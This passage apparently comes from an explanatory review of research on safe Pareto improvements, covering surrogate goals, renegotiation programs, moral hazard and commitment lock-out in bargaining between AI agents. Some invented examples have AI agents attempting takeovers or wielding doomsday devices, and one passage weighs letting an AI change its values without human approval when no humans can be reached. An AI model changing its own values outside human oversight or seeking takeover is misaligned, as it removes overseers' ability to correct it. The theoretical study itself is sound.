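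It's also unclear when "first" is. Someone who might adopt a surrogate goal has usually already signed contracts, built a reputation and perhaps trained AI systems. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Oesterheld imagines instructing an AI to manage his resources in 20 years. He thinks it would be a problem if he spent those years making many decisions differently because he knew he would eventually use surrogate goals. Even if the AI had the surrogate goal before it began to negotiate, the order would still be wrong, because its owner would already have made decisions that affected the bargaining.

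If Bob's agent refuses every threat, Alice can't easily tell whether it would have done so anyway or whether Bob chose that policy because he expected threats to become harmless. She couldn't find out by inspecting the agent's current goals, because the difference lies in the history of Bob's decisions.

An early decision by AI developers could also unintentionally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal later. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval, which could be a sensible precaution against AI systems acquiring dangerous goals. But if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, an AI under this rule could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns of an opposite mistake, in which attempts to stop AI systems from making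 hasty commitments excessively delay commitments that support SPIs.

### Improving on every program

The other proposed solution is to compare the SPI with much more than the default. This uses the broader definition of an SPI as a transformation of programs, which DiGiovanni states for a list of programs p, one for each party. The parties don't yet know which programs they will use, perhaps because they might change their minds after more thought. Let u(p) be the parties' payoffs in the original game when they follow p. A transformation f of the programs is an SPI on a set P if

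for every p in P, u(f(p)) ≥ u(p),

where the inequality has to hold for every party. Earlier definitions correspond to different choices of P and f.

| Framework | P, the ways the parties might have played | f, the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's changed games | Pairs (Π, Γ), with Γ fixed | (Π, Γ) becomes (Π, Γˢ) |
| Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games | The same | (Π, Γ) becomes (Π, (T, Ψ)), where T is the token game and Ψ turns its results into outcomes of Γ |
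| DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's program games | Any set of conditional commitments | p becomes f(p) |

According to DiGiovanni, Oesterheld says the original definition was also meant to allow a more general P. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Theorem 3 still holds if the representatives receive instructions other than a game to play.

If f is an SPI on a large enough P, the parties can apply f to any alternative someone suggests, and the result will be at least as good for everyone. In Bob's case, P would include giving in half the time and always refusing. Adding the surrogate goal improves the first and doesn't make the second worse. Like decision factorization, this solution compares payoffs only within a row of the table.

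The changed game for Aliceland and Bobbesia fails this broader test. It puts a contest between leaders in place of whatever the countries would have done, so if P includes the treaty, Bobbesia's payoff could fall from 1 to 0. Renegotiation does better. It changes nothing unless there is a conflict, so two countries that would have signed the treaty would still sign it.

Passing the broader test doesn't show that a party chose a good program to begin with. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, agents A and B are negotiating over a successor AI's values. A demands a 50% share whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both try to take over without using doomsday devices. The payoffs below are invented, and the second row adds a version of B that demands only 50%.

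| B's demand | Payoffs without renegotiation | Payoffs with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| 50% | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Renegotiation is at least as good in both rows. But if B demands 80% and renegotiates, both agents do worse than if B had demanded 50% without renegotiation. The definition therefore can't be used to choose B's demand. It also doesn't require B to make the same demand it would have made if renegotiation had been impossible, so renegotiation could satisfy the definition even if the prospect of a milder conflict had led B to demand more.

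The result also depends on which programs P includes, since a program can react to the transformation itself. Suppose B's program demands 50% from ordinary programs but sets off the device whenever it meets a renegotiation program. Without renegotiation, A and B get 50 each. If both add renegotiation and B's original program is then run against A's new one, they end up in conflict and get 20 each at best. To avoid this, the new programs have to work out what the two original programs would have done against each other and start from that result. Each party must then be able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in a situation that never arises.

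## Do parties demand more when they expect conflict to be cheaper?

A renegotiation program can work out what two original programs would have done against each other, but their owners may have written those programs differently because they expected renegotiation. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard. A country has less reason to avoid a clash if it expects any clash to be harmless, just as a driver has less reason to park carefully if insurance covers every dent.

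Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition excludes this effect because it uses the same Π for both games, as if the representatives would play the same way whether or not anyone had heard of SPIs. If the parties expect an SPI and therefore choose tougher representatives, who play according to Π′, the parties get u(Π′(Γˢ)). The proof doesn't cover this payoff, which could be lower than u(Π(Γ)).

Suppose each parliament in the Demand Game can appoint either a cautious commission, which always refrains, or a tough one, which always demands. The table shows Aliceland's actual payoffs.

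| Aliceland's commission | Bobbesia's commission | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | Tough | −3 | 1 |
| Tough | Cautious | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious | Tough | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | Cautious | 1 | 1 |

In the original game, Aliceland has to weigh the chance of winning the desert against the risk of war. In the changed game, a tough commission is better by 1 whichever kind Bobbesia appoints. So both countries appoint tough commissions and get 1 each, and a country that would have won the desert loses 1. The same thing happened when the parliaments only banned armies. The instruction to treat a clash of leaders as a war stops the commissions from demanding more, but the parliaments that appoint them follow no such instruction.

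### The caravan and the bandits

Vojta Kovařík developed this objection in a 2021 post, *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals*. In his example, a merchant sends a caravan carrying $10 worth of goods through bandit country. Each side needs $1 worth of food, but the bandits can forage for theirs if they leave the caravan alone. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides. If the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest.

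Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if the bandits were armed. The payoffs below follow from the story, with the merchant's listed first.

| | Armed ambush | Unarmed ambush |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan would act the same either way, both sides do better when the bandits come unarmed. Kovařík assumes the caravan gives in by default, so the SPI should raise both payoffs from 3 to 4.

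But the merchant decides what the caravan does. If he expects unarmed bandits, he gets 9 by telling the caravan to resist and 4 by telling it to give in. The bandits still prefer to come unarmed against a caravan that resists, because they get −1 instead of −2. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for the caravan to resist and the bandits to come unarmed, which leaves the bandits 4 worse off than if nobody had thought of the SPI.

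If the bandits can give up and become farmers for a payoff of 1, they will, and most people would welcome that. Kovařík therefore also considers a version that replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers give up, caravans can no longer get through, so the merchant stays at home and gets 0, while the rangers get 1. Before the SPI became available, each side got 3.

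The parties don't have to plan any of this. Kovařík imagines many merchants and many groups of bandits who meet at random, with the more profitable strategies becoming more common over time. A merchant might, for example, keep rehiring the guards who bring back the most goods. Unarmed ambushes spread first because they do better than armed ones against every caravan. If a share ε of the ambushes is still armed, a merchant earns 9 − 11ε on average by resisting and 4 − ε by giving in, so resisting spreads once more than half of the ambushes are unarmed. Kovařík expects something similar if people and institutions repeatedly use AI agents to negotiate for them. Anyone who kept their agents as cautious as before could lose out to competitors with more aggressive ones.

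The result depends on the setting. If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant gives his instructions, they should refuse the SPI and come armed. The merchant then tells the caravan to give in, and the bandits get 3 instead of −1. If the same parties keep meeting indefinitely, there can be an equilibrium in which the bandits ambush unarmed and the caravans give in, because the bandits can threaten to arm themselves again if the merchant starts to resist.

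Kovařík uses a fairy tale to explain what the proof leaves out. After the representatives have left and nobody can change their instructions, a fairy whom nobody had suspected of existing offers the principals a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones. They can safely sign because the offer came too late to influence any of their other decisions. Without the fairy, signing is safe only if the parties make all their other decisions as if SPIs did not exist.

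### Can the parties hold everything else fixed?

Oesterheld replied in the comments that he and the others who developed the idea knew about this requirement and had already stated it. Kovařík agreed, and added a note to his post saying that the objections weren't new. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, for example, had recommended that an agent ideally respond to threats as it did before it changed its goals. The remaining disagreement is about how often the parties can meet the requirement.

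Oesterheld considers it fairly realistic in some situations to assume that parties won't demand more when they expect conflict to be less harmful. If an agent changes its own goals on the spot, the new goals guide everything it does afterwards, including how hard it bargains. An SPI for a single isolated dispute also leaves the parties few other decisions to adjust.

He also describes two people who send lawyers to negotiate for them. The clients sign a contract to pay each lawyer only according to the payoffs of the changed game. The lawyers may know that their clients no longer mind conflict, but even if a client begged his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would lose money by following that request.

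The clients can still choose which lawyers to hire. Oesterheld acknowledges that a client who knew which lawyers were aggressive might hire one, but he doubts that clients can easily find this out and thinks many would just use their regular lawyer. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

Another participant in the discussion argued for a stronger promise, in which the caravan works out what it would do if every ambush were armed and does that whether or not the bandits have weapons. With the payoffs above, the caravan would then give in and both sides would get 4. If the caravan promises only to treat armed and unarmed ambushes alike, the merchant can still tell it to resist both. The bandits should refuse to come unarmed in return for any weaker promise.

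Kovařík accepted this but couldn't see how anyone would make such a promise. Bandits may be able to check that a caravan has adopted the SPI, and a merchant can build a reputation for using it. But bandits can't easily check whether the caravan resists more often than it would have if nobody had invented SPIs, because history might then have gone quite differently. Kovařík thought very advanced AI systems might be able to make the stronger promise, though they might also come up with SPIs without help.

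His post suggests partial remedies. The parties could compensate whichever side the SPI makes worse off, or use agents that have committed not to change their policy for a certain period. These remedies rely on ordinary contracts, which is one reason he suspects SPIs will achieve roughly what people can already achieve with contracts and a little openness. He was 75% confident in this, but called that figure a wild guess.

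### How much tougher would the drivers have to be?

Chicken with Concede can give an idea of how much moral hazard an SPI can withstand. The calculations here use Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoffs but do not come from the literature. If each driver dares with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium with randomising, each expects 2.67 from the original game and 3.83 from the token game. Now suppose the drivers become tougher because they expect the token game, and each dares with probability q. Each then expects

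−2q² + 5q(1 − q) + 3(1 − q)q + 4(1 − q)² = 4 − 6q².

This is below 2.67 once q exceeds about 0.47. So the drivers could dare more than twice as often as before and still be better off, but if they dared three times as often, both would be worse off than without the SPI. Two token Dares lead to a real crash with probability 5/12, so real crashes are already more common than in the original game once q exceeds 0.26.

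An SPI that only makes crashes milder is less robust. In the earlier example, thick bumpers make a crash worth −2 instead of −9, so each driver's expected payoff is 3 − 5q².

| Chance that each driver dares | Expected payoff in the token game | Expected payoff with bumpers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 3.83 | 2.86 |
| 1/4 | 3.63 | 2.69 |
| 2/5 | 3.04 | 2.20 |
| 1/2 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 3/5 | 1.84 | 1.20 |

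Drivers are also more tempted to become tougher when they have bumpers. If they choose representatives who act on the true payoffs, the equilibrium probability of daring rises to 2/5, and both drivers are worse off than they would be without bumpers.

The token game doesn't create that temptation, at least for drivers who care only about expected payoffs. It halves both the advantage of winning and the loss from a crash, so a driver has the same reason to dare as before. The same is true of choosing a representative, because any choice that used to give an expected payoff of v now gives 0.5v + 2.5. The drivers might still become tougher by mistake, for instance if they noticed that crashes were milder but forgot that the prize had shrunk. If only one of them makes this mistake, the other can swerve and be sure of at least 3.

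The risk of moral hazard depends on the kind of SPI. The changed Demand Game, renegotiation and surrogate goals make conflict less harmful without changing what a party gains if its demand succeeds, which gives whoever sets the demands a reason to raise them. A token game that rescales all of a party's payoffs together doesn't create this incentive.

### Three conditions on demands

DiGiovanni proposes three conditions that separate the effect of an SPI on a given program from its effect on which program a party chooses. Let pᵢ be party i's original program, f the transformation that adds the SPI, and d(pᵢ) the demands that pᵢ makes.

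An SPI is demand-preserving if, for every party i,

d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ).

Renegotiation preserves demands because a party using it bargains as before and does something new only if there is a conflict. If the SPI raised a party's demands, it could cause more conflicts, and if it lowered them, others could exploit that party. But demand preservation doesn't prevent moral hazard, because a party that expects the SPI can choose a more demanding pᵢ to begin with.

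The other two conditions require demand preservation and also restrict the choice of pᵢ:

- Under participation independence, pᵢ is the program that party i would have chosen if the others had used their original programs without the SPI.
- Under foreknowledge independence, pᵢ is the program that party i would have chosen if it had believed that the others would do so.

DiGiovanni describes these definitions as provisional. They can give different results, for example when an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the counterpart would refuse.

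| What the agent expected | What the counterpart does | What the agent demands |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart will take part | Takes part | 60% |
| The counterpart will take part | Refuses | 60% |
| The counterpart will refuse | Refuses | 50% |

The agent satisfies participation independence because its demand is the same in the first two rows, but it violates foreknowledge independence because its demand is lower in the last row.

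Suppose, as an invented example, that the counterpart demands 50%, a real conflict leaves both sides with 0, and the SPI substitutes a milder conflict that leaves each with 20. Once the agent has settled on demanding 60%, the counterpart gets 20 by taking part in the SPI and 0 by refusing, so it should take part. But if the agent had expected a refusal, the two sides would have agreed on an equal split and got 50 each.

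Participation independence means that the agent's demands don't depend on whether the counterpart takes part. If this holds, taking part leaves the counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would. The condition is easy to meet if both sides commit at the same time, because neither can see what the other has done before choosing its program. Under some further assumptions about parties that opt out, participation independence is enough to make taking part worthwhile.

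However, participation independence doesn't resolve Kovařík's objection. A merchant who tells his caravan to resist every ambush satisfies participation independence, since the caravan resists whether or not the bandits come armed. The bandits do better by coming unarmed, but they would have done even better without the SPI. Foreknowledge independence would rule out the merchant's instruction, because he would have told the caravan to give in if he had expected weapons. DiGiovanni traces foreknowledge independence to Kovařík's post, Oesterheld's reply and Baumann's idea of threatener-neutrality.

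Foreknowledge independence is the contested condition. According to DiGiovanni, some researchers consider it important, but the precise argument for it is less clear. One advantage is that it protects a developer whose AI meets others that won't use SPIs. The AI makes the same demands of them as it would have without relying on an SPI, so adding the SPI doesn't cause new conflicts. In the example above, an agent that wrongly expects its counterpart to take part ends up in a real conflict over a pie the two could have shared equally.

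However, the counterpart gains by taking part even when the agent violates foreknowledge independence, so the condition may not be necessary for an SPI to be adopted. Meeting the condition might also require more careful planning from developers, who could have to make sure that an AI with a surrogate goal sets its own demands instead of leaving them to people with no stake in the threats. DiGiovanni's agenda lists whether the condition is necessary as a research priority.

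### Selling the cost of a clash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a scheme that leaves a clash as bad for the players as before and gives them their gain as a fixed sum instead. The scheme works even for ordinary Chicken without Concede, where no token game with payments between the drivers is an SPI.

The drivers play a token game, but they agree that both will swerve on the road whatever the result. If the row driver wins, the column driver pays the row driver 2, which changes the payoffs from (3, 3) to (5, 1). If both choose Dare in the token game, each pays 12 to an outsider and ends up with −9, the same payoff as in a crash.

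Before they play, the drivers sell the right to receive the 24 to what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an outside bettor. If the bettor expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6, this right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers split the price, so each is 1/3 better off whatever happens, and each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3. In Chicken with Concede, where the drivers' total can reach 8, the same method would raise each driver's expected payoff to 4, slightly more than the 3.83 from the earlier token game.

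In general, the players agree to carry out an outcome with the highest total payoff. They pay the bettor the difference between that total and the total for the outcome they reached in the token game, and pay each other so that everyone ends up with their original payoff plus a share of the price. The bettor owes nothing more after the sale, so even a very cautious bettor should offer something unless they are certain that the right is worthless. Any price above zero gives the players an SPI, but the bettor is gambling and may lose what they paid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare the scheme to insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out if things go badly.

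Each payoff rises by the same amount, so the drivers have no new reason to dare once the sale is complete. The scheme does, however, depend on three assumptions:

- Before the sale, the players commit to nothing except the token game itself.
- The bettor has no influence on how they play.
- The players don't change their beliefs about each other because of the price.

Without the first assumption, a driver could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Suppose everyone expects the column driver to dare with probability 1/6, and the row driver commits to daring for certain. The right is now worth 4 instead of 2/3, so each driver's share of the price rises from 1/3 to 2. The row driver still expects 2.67 from the game itself, because the column driver's randomising makes daring and swerving equally good for the row driver. Including the share of the price, the row driver's total rises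 from 3 to 4.67, while the column driver's falls from 3 to 1.33, which is less than it would have been without the scheme. The column driver would do better to swerve, but then the bettor would have paid 4 for nothing. Appointing a visibly tougher representative before the sale would have much the same effect, so the players also need to hold that choice fixed.

The second assumption is needed because the bettor profits from a clash. If the row driver were about to win, the bettor could pay the column driver 11 to dare too. The column driver would then end up with 2 instead of 1, and the bettor would collect 24. The row driver would get −9 instead of 5.

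As for the third, a high price suggests that somebody thinks a clash is likely, and a driver who concludes that the other is likely to dare might swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that a third party could hold the money and keep the price secret until the game is over.

If no outsider is willing to estimate the chance of a clash, two groups playing separate games can swap these rights instead, which requires no probability estimates. Each group then pays for its own bad outcomes and receives money when the other group has one. The gain depends on luck, but nobody can lose from the swap. There is also no price to push up, so a group can't profit by making its own clashes more likely.

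## Would a self-interested agent agree to take part?

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off if they all take part. This doesn't guarantee that each party will want to take part, because each must also consider what happens if the others don't, and whether the others will treat it differently for being willing.

The decision is easiest if the parties can sign a single contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed, an option Oesterheld and Conitzer mention. If anyone refuses, they all play the original game, and the SPI is by definition at least as good as that for every party. Without such a contract, each party has to bind itself separately.

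### One equilibrium among many

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 1 covers this second case. Let vᵢ be player i's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on i when i responds as well as it can. In the Demand Game this payoff is 0, because a country facing an invasion does best to keep its own army at home. By the theorem, if default play gives every player i an expected payoff of at least vᵢ, then any SPI is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the program game.

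To prove this, let every player submit the same program:

1. If all the programs are identical to this one, have the representative play the changed game Γˢ.
2. If player j has submitted something else, play the strategy that holds j to vⱼ.

A player j who deviates gets at most vⱼ, and

vⱼ ≤ E[uⱼ(Π(Γ))] ≤ E[uⱼ(Π(Γˢ))].

The first inequality is the theorem's condition, and the second follows from the definition of an SPI. The programs compare their text because a more natural instruction, such as "play the changed game if the other program would", could cause an endless loop, since each program would have to run the other before it could act.

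The token game for Chicken with Concede shows why the condition on the default matters. Suppose both representatives are certain to dare. Each driver gets −9 by default and −2 in the token game, so the token game is a large improvement. But a driver who refuses it and swerves gets 1 even if the other driver dares, so each driver would do better by staying out.

Even when the condition holds, Theorem 1 is weak evidence that anyone will adopt an SPI. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that any payoff profile the players can reach by randomising independently is the result of some program equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least its minimax payoff. In the Demand Game, for example, each country could submit a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to send the army, but always sends it if the other country's program is different. War would break out a quarter of the time, and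 each country's expected payoff would be 0. Neither could gain by changing its program, because it would then face an army and get at most 0. These programs therefore form an equilibrium, just as the SPI does, even though they risk war needlessly.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that, with results of this kind, the players must still agree on a particular outcome, which may require them to agree on what would have happened by default. An SPI avoids disagreement about the default, but each country still needs a reason to expect the other to submit the matching program.

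A country that guesses wrong can also end up worse off. If only Aliceland submits the program from the proof, that program sends Aliceland's army because Bobbesia's program is different. If Bobbesia's commission sends its army too, the two countries go to war, even if Alice would have kept her army at home by default.

### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program avoids this risk because it goes back to its usual behaviour if the other side doesn't take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* investigates when an agent would choose such a program for its own benefit. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer, the paper assumes that each player assigns probabilities to what the other will do and maximises its expected payoff. These probabilities may be wrong, so the players can still fail to coordinate.

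In the paper's example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | Worth to the first person | Worth to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each person thinks that the other has told their assistant either to insist on their own favourite slot or to give way only to a program that always insists. Insisting is then worth 3 times the chance that the other gives way, while accepting the other's favourite slot is worth 1 for certain. Anyone who puts that chance above one third should insist. If both insist, there is no meeting and both get 0.

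Renegotiation could turn every such failure into a meeting in Slot 3. Each player submits a program with two parts. The default program bargains as the player would have anyway, and the renegotiation function maps every outcome to another that is at least as good for everyone. The table applies this to the earlier dispute over a successor's values, in which A demands 50% and B uses a doomsday device to back its demand for 80%.

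| Line | What the program does | What happens with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program | Both are |
| 2 | Works out what the two default programs would do against each other | The demands clash and B sets off the device |
| 3 | Checks whether both renegotiation functions replace this outcome with the same one | Both replace it with attempts to take over without doomsday devices |
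| 4 | If so, plays its part in the new outcome | Both attempt a takeover, and B leaves the device alone |
| 5–6 | If the functions disagree, plays its part in the outcome from line 2 | B would set off the device |
| 7–8 | If the other program doesn't renegotiate, runs its own default program against it | A would demand 50%, and B would set off the device |

If both players add the same renegotiation function to their programs, the change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), whatever their default programs are. It affects the outcome only if the programs reach line 4, which can't make either player worse off.

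### When each player prefers to renegotiate

The paper's Proposition 2 concerns a player's decision about its own program. Write pᵢ for player i's renegotiation program, dᵢ for the default program inside it, and pⱼ(pᵢ) for what the other player's program does when it meets pᵢ. The proposition requires player i to be certain that two things are true whenever the programs don't end up renegotiating:

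- pⱼ(pᵢ) = pⱼ(dᵢ). The other program treats i's renegotiation program exactly as it would treat i's default program.
- If pⱼ is also a renegotiation program, then dᵢ(pⱼ) = dᵢ(dⱼ). Player i's default program makes no distinction between the other's renegotiation program and the default inside it. (This has to hold only for default programs that are optimal given i's beliefs.)

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe this as being certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. The proposition applies to any situation in which every player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, but at least one player doesn't renegotiate. If each program that doesn't renegotiate becomes the default part of one that does, then by the proposition every player's program is still the best one given that player's beliefs.

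The proof compares player i's payoff before and after the change against each program that i thinks the other might use.

| The other program | What changes for player i |
|---|---|
| Doesn't renegotiate | Nothing, because both programs act as before |
| Renegotiates, but proposes a different outcome | Nothing, because both play their parts in the default outcome |
| Renegotiates and proposes the same outcome | Player i does at least as well as before |

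Player i never loses by taking part, so it doesn't need to know how likely each row is before agreeing. It can still agree if it is badly wrong about how often the other player will give way, as the two people arranging a meeting were.

However, this gives players only a weak preference for renegotiation. A player who is sure that the other won't renegotiate gains nothing by doing so, and the paper has to assume that players choose renegotiation when they are otherwise indifferent. A small loss from taking part could change that choice. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a milder conflict is worth 20 to A and a real one 0. If writing the program and having it verified lowers A's payoff by 1, A should do it only if there is more than a 5% chance that the demands will clash and that B will propose the same replacement. If both agents think the chance is smaller, neither writes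 the program or learns that the other would have been willing.

### Fear of harder bargaining

In his research agenda, DiGiovanni distinguishes two reasons why A might worry that taking part will make B bargain harder. One is that B might also take part and demand more because it expects any conflict to be mild. A can deal with this by agreeing to the SPI only if B's demands satisfy participation independence.

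The other risk is that B opts out but demands more from A because A is willing to take part. A can't protect itself by withdrawing its offer, because B wasn't going to accept it. The proposition therefore needs an assumption about how agents that opt out will behave.

The paper defends the assumption on the grounds that a renegotiation program treats such agents just as its default program would, so it would be odd for them to punish it. The agenda adds that A can limit the milder conflict to agents that don't bargain harder against users of SPIs. An agent that bargained harder to exploit the milder conflict would then lose access to it.

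If A isn't certain, taking part is a gamble. Suppose an equal split is worth 50 to A. With some opponents, A would have had a real conflict, and renegotiation raises its payoff from 0 to 20. Others would have agreed to an equal split but demand 80% from anyone who uses SPIs, which causes a conflict and lowers A's payoff from 50 to 0. A should take part only if it is more than 2.5 times as likely to meet the first kind of opponent as the second. If the chance of meeting the second kind is 10%, the chance of meeting the first must be above 25%.

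#### Judging by coarse facts

An opponent might demand more from A without wanting to punish it. The paper assumes that agents set their demands by reading each other's programs closely. But DiGiovanni reports that James Faville and Lukas Finnveden object that agents might rely on coarser facts, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because responding to details can leave them open to exploitation. In the meeting example, if an assistant gives way to any program that always insists on Slot 1, people have a reason to submit that program.

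Suppose B can demand 50% and be sure of agreement, or demand 80% and get nothing if A refuses. The larger demand is better for B if A is more than 62.5% likely to accept it. If B believes that 70% of agents that use SPIs would accept, but only 50% of other agents would, it demands 80% from A because A uses SPIs. But A's program never accepts less than half, so they end up in a conflict that B could have avoided by reading A's program.

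The objection is strongest if willingness to use SPIs is a sign of caution. An SPI that preserves demands doesn't make an agent more likely to give in, but cautious agents might be more likely to adopt one. B's rule could then be reasonable on average and still be wrong about A. If the dispute is a single negotiation with very high stakes, B won't get a chance to learn from its mistake.

#### Unconditional offers

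Finnveden also found a flaw in a more elaborate program from the same paper. In this program, each side proposes a set of acceptable outcomes. The paper uses it to guarantee each player at least the Pareto meet minimum, the least that player gets in any efficient outcome. But the program offers this fallback to anyone who uses the same type of program, so a counterpart has little to lose by holding out for more when they renegotiate.

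For example, suppose a real conflict is worth −50 to B and the fallback is worth 0. While renegotiating, B can accept 50 or hold out for 80. Without the fallback, holding out is worthwhile only if A is more than 77% likely to give in. With the fallback, the figure drops to 62.5%. This gives B a reason to respond to A's offer by becoming less flexible, which the proof assumes B won't do.

DiGiovanni thinks A could avoid this by making the offer conditional on B not becoming less flexible, but says this still needs to be confirmed formally.

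### If one agent commits first

Both results in the paper assume that the agents choose their programs independently. Otherwise, A's choice might influence B's. For example, A could publish its program first, and B could then write a program in response. DiGiovanni says that in unpublished work the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but that this needs more careful checking.

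The paper assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, and it leaves open what happens when a first mover's decision to renegotiate could reveal private information. If B doesn't know how much A would suffer in a conflict, it might infer from A's interest in a milder conflict that A would suffer a great deal. B would then have a reason to demand more, even if it read A's program perfectly.

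The first mover might also have a better option than an SPI. If Aliceland can bind itself before Bobbesia acts, it can commit to sending its army. Bobbesia's best response is to keep its own army at home, which gives Aliceland 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this objection for SPIs in which only one player can commit. They accept that such a player should often commit to the action that suits it best, but point out that the other player may not comply. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. In theory the second player should accept almost any amount, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split.

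Countries and companies may likewise retaliate against a commitment that clearly leaves them worse off, out of a sense of fairness or to build a reputation for resisting coercion. They have no such reason to resist an SPI, and Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a reputation for accepting SPIs is an advantage. Suppose each commission in the Demand Game would demand the desert with probability 1/4. With the SPI, the game is then worth 1 to Aliceland. If Bobbesia would respond to Aliceland's commitment to invade by going to war with probability r, that commitment is worth 2 − 5r to Aliceland. So Aliceland should prefer the SPI if r is above 20%.

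Simultaneous choices aren't necessarily independent either. The proof of Proposition 2 compares programs for A while holding B's fixed. If A and B are copies of the same AI, A might treat its own choice as evidence of B's, and that comparison would no longer be enough to settle what A should do. DiGiovanni also suggests that advanced AIs might respond both to the other side's commitment and to the beliefs or decision theory (the rule for choosing between actions) that led to it. Which of these attitudes would make an AI more willing to use SPIs is still an open question.

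The right time to commit depends on the answers. If SPIs are less attractive to an agent that moves second, waiting too long could rule them out.

### Checking what a program would have done

A can safely offer the milder conflict only if it can tell how B would have behaved without the offer. Suppose B's program contains the rule "demand 80% from programs that renegotiate and 50% from all others". If A can read this rule, it can refuse to renegotiate with B. But if A sees only that B has demanded 80%, it can't tell whether B is exploiting the offer or would have demanded 80% from anyone.

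The paper avoids this problem by assuming that players can read each other's source code precisely, check that a program follows the required template, and rely on every program to finish running.

Some existing commitments come fairly close to this. In the paper's example, countries negotiating over the climate could pass bills that bind them to particular policies depending on the terms of other countries' bills. Another country could read such a bill and see what it would require in cases that never arise. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, could have the same property.

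An AI agent whose behaviour comes from a neural network would be much harder to check, because nobody can read its conditional rules in the same way. A could run a copy of B against two versions of itself, one with renegotiation and one without, and compare B's demands. But A would need a faithful copy, and B would have to behave in the test as it would in the real negotiation. Surrogate goals would have an advantage here if it were enough to verify that B has the goal and full control of the bargaining.

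### Commitments that rule out SPIs

Early decisions can rule out an SPI by making an agent unable to take part, or by giving its counterparts a reason to refuse. DiGiovanni calls these implementation lock-out and incentive lock-out. A rule that an AI must never change its values could cause implementation lock-out by preventing the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. An AI that had committed to demanding more from every user of SPIs would cause incentive lock-out, because its counterparts could no longer be sure that renegotiating was harmless.

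An AI could easily make such a commitment in haste. In the agenda's example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Either could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI might leave the clause out because an opponent that saw it could demand a large share and wait for the AI to back down. A renegotiation clause has less of this weakness, since the AI keeps its demand and changes only what happens if the demands conflict. An AI that knew only of the withdrawal clause might still choose to commit unconditionally.

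Developers could cause the same problem without thinking about bargaining, through the goals they train into a system or the commitments they make when they deploy it. DiGiovanni proposes a checklist of risk factors for developers and AI systems to consult, and suggests that companies include good explanations of SPIs in their training data. He acknowledges that a checklist would do little to stop each side from racing to commit first. Attempts to prevent lock-out could also have large and harmful side effects on how AI systems behave elsewhere.

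According to the agenda, AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without any special effort, though this is not overwhelmingly likely. Even if nobody rules SPIs out, the systems might adopt them only after a conflict has begun.

### How well current models reason about SPIs

There is little evidence about whether today's AI models would recognise a good reason to take part. DiGiovanni reports that the Center on Long-Term Risk has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial background material, though they help with some tasks. He describes this evidence as anecdotal, and it concerns how useful the models are as research assistants, which may differ from how they would act in a negotiation.

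The Center plans to test the second question more directly by checking whether models recommend commitments that are incompatible with SPIs, including when a user asks for one, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI when it would clearly help. It would also test whether models reject SPIs because they misunderstand the other side's incentives, or treat disputed questions in the theory as settled. It plans to start with ordinary conversations and then move on to negotiations between AI agents that can delegate to further agents.

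DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and says it is unclear how well results from current systems will apply to future ones.

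## Can proposing or refusing an improvement be used as leverage?

Two parties may both be willing to use an SPI but want different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. The Demand Game has only one SPI that changes anything, but they describe an extension in which each country has another unarmed action, DL′. It works like DL, except that Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both countries choose it. Suppose this outcome is worth the same to each country as Aliceland winning the original game. If the parliaments replace war with a clash of DL actions, each country gets 1. If they use DL′, Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0. Either result is better for both countries than war, which gives each −3, but they disagree about which to use. Without an agreement, they are left with the original game and the risk of war.

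A party might gain leverage over this choice by proposing an SPI that favours it, by announcing its proposal first, or by refusing to take part unless the other side compensates it. A proposal could also give the other side leverage by revealing how much the proposer fears conflict.

### Three improvements on the same game

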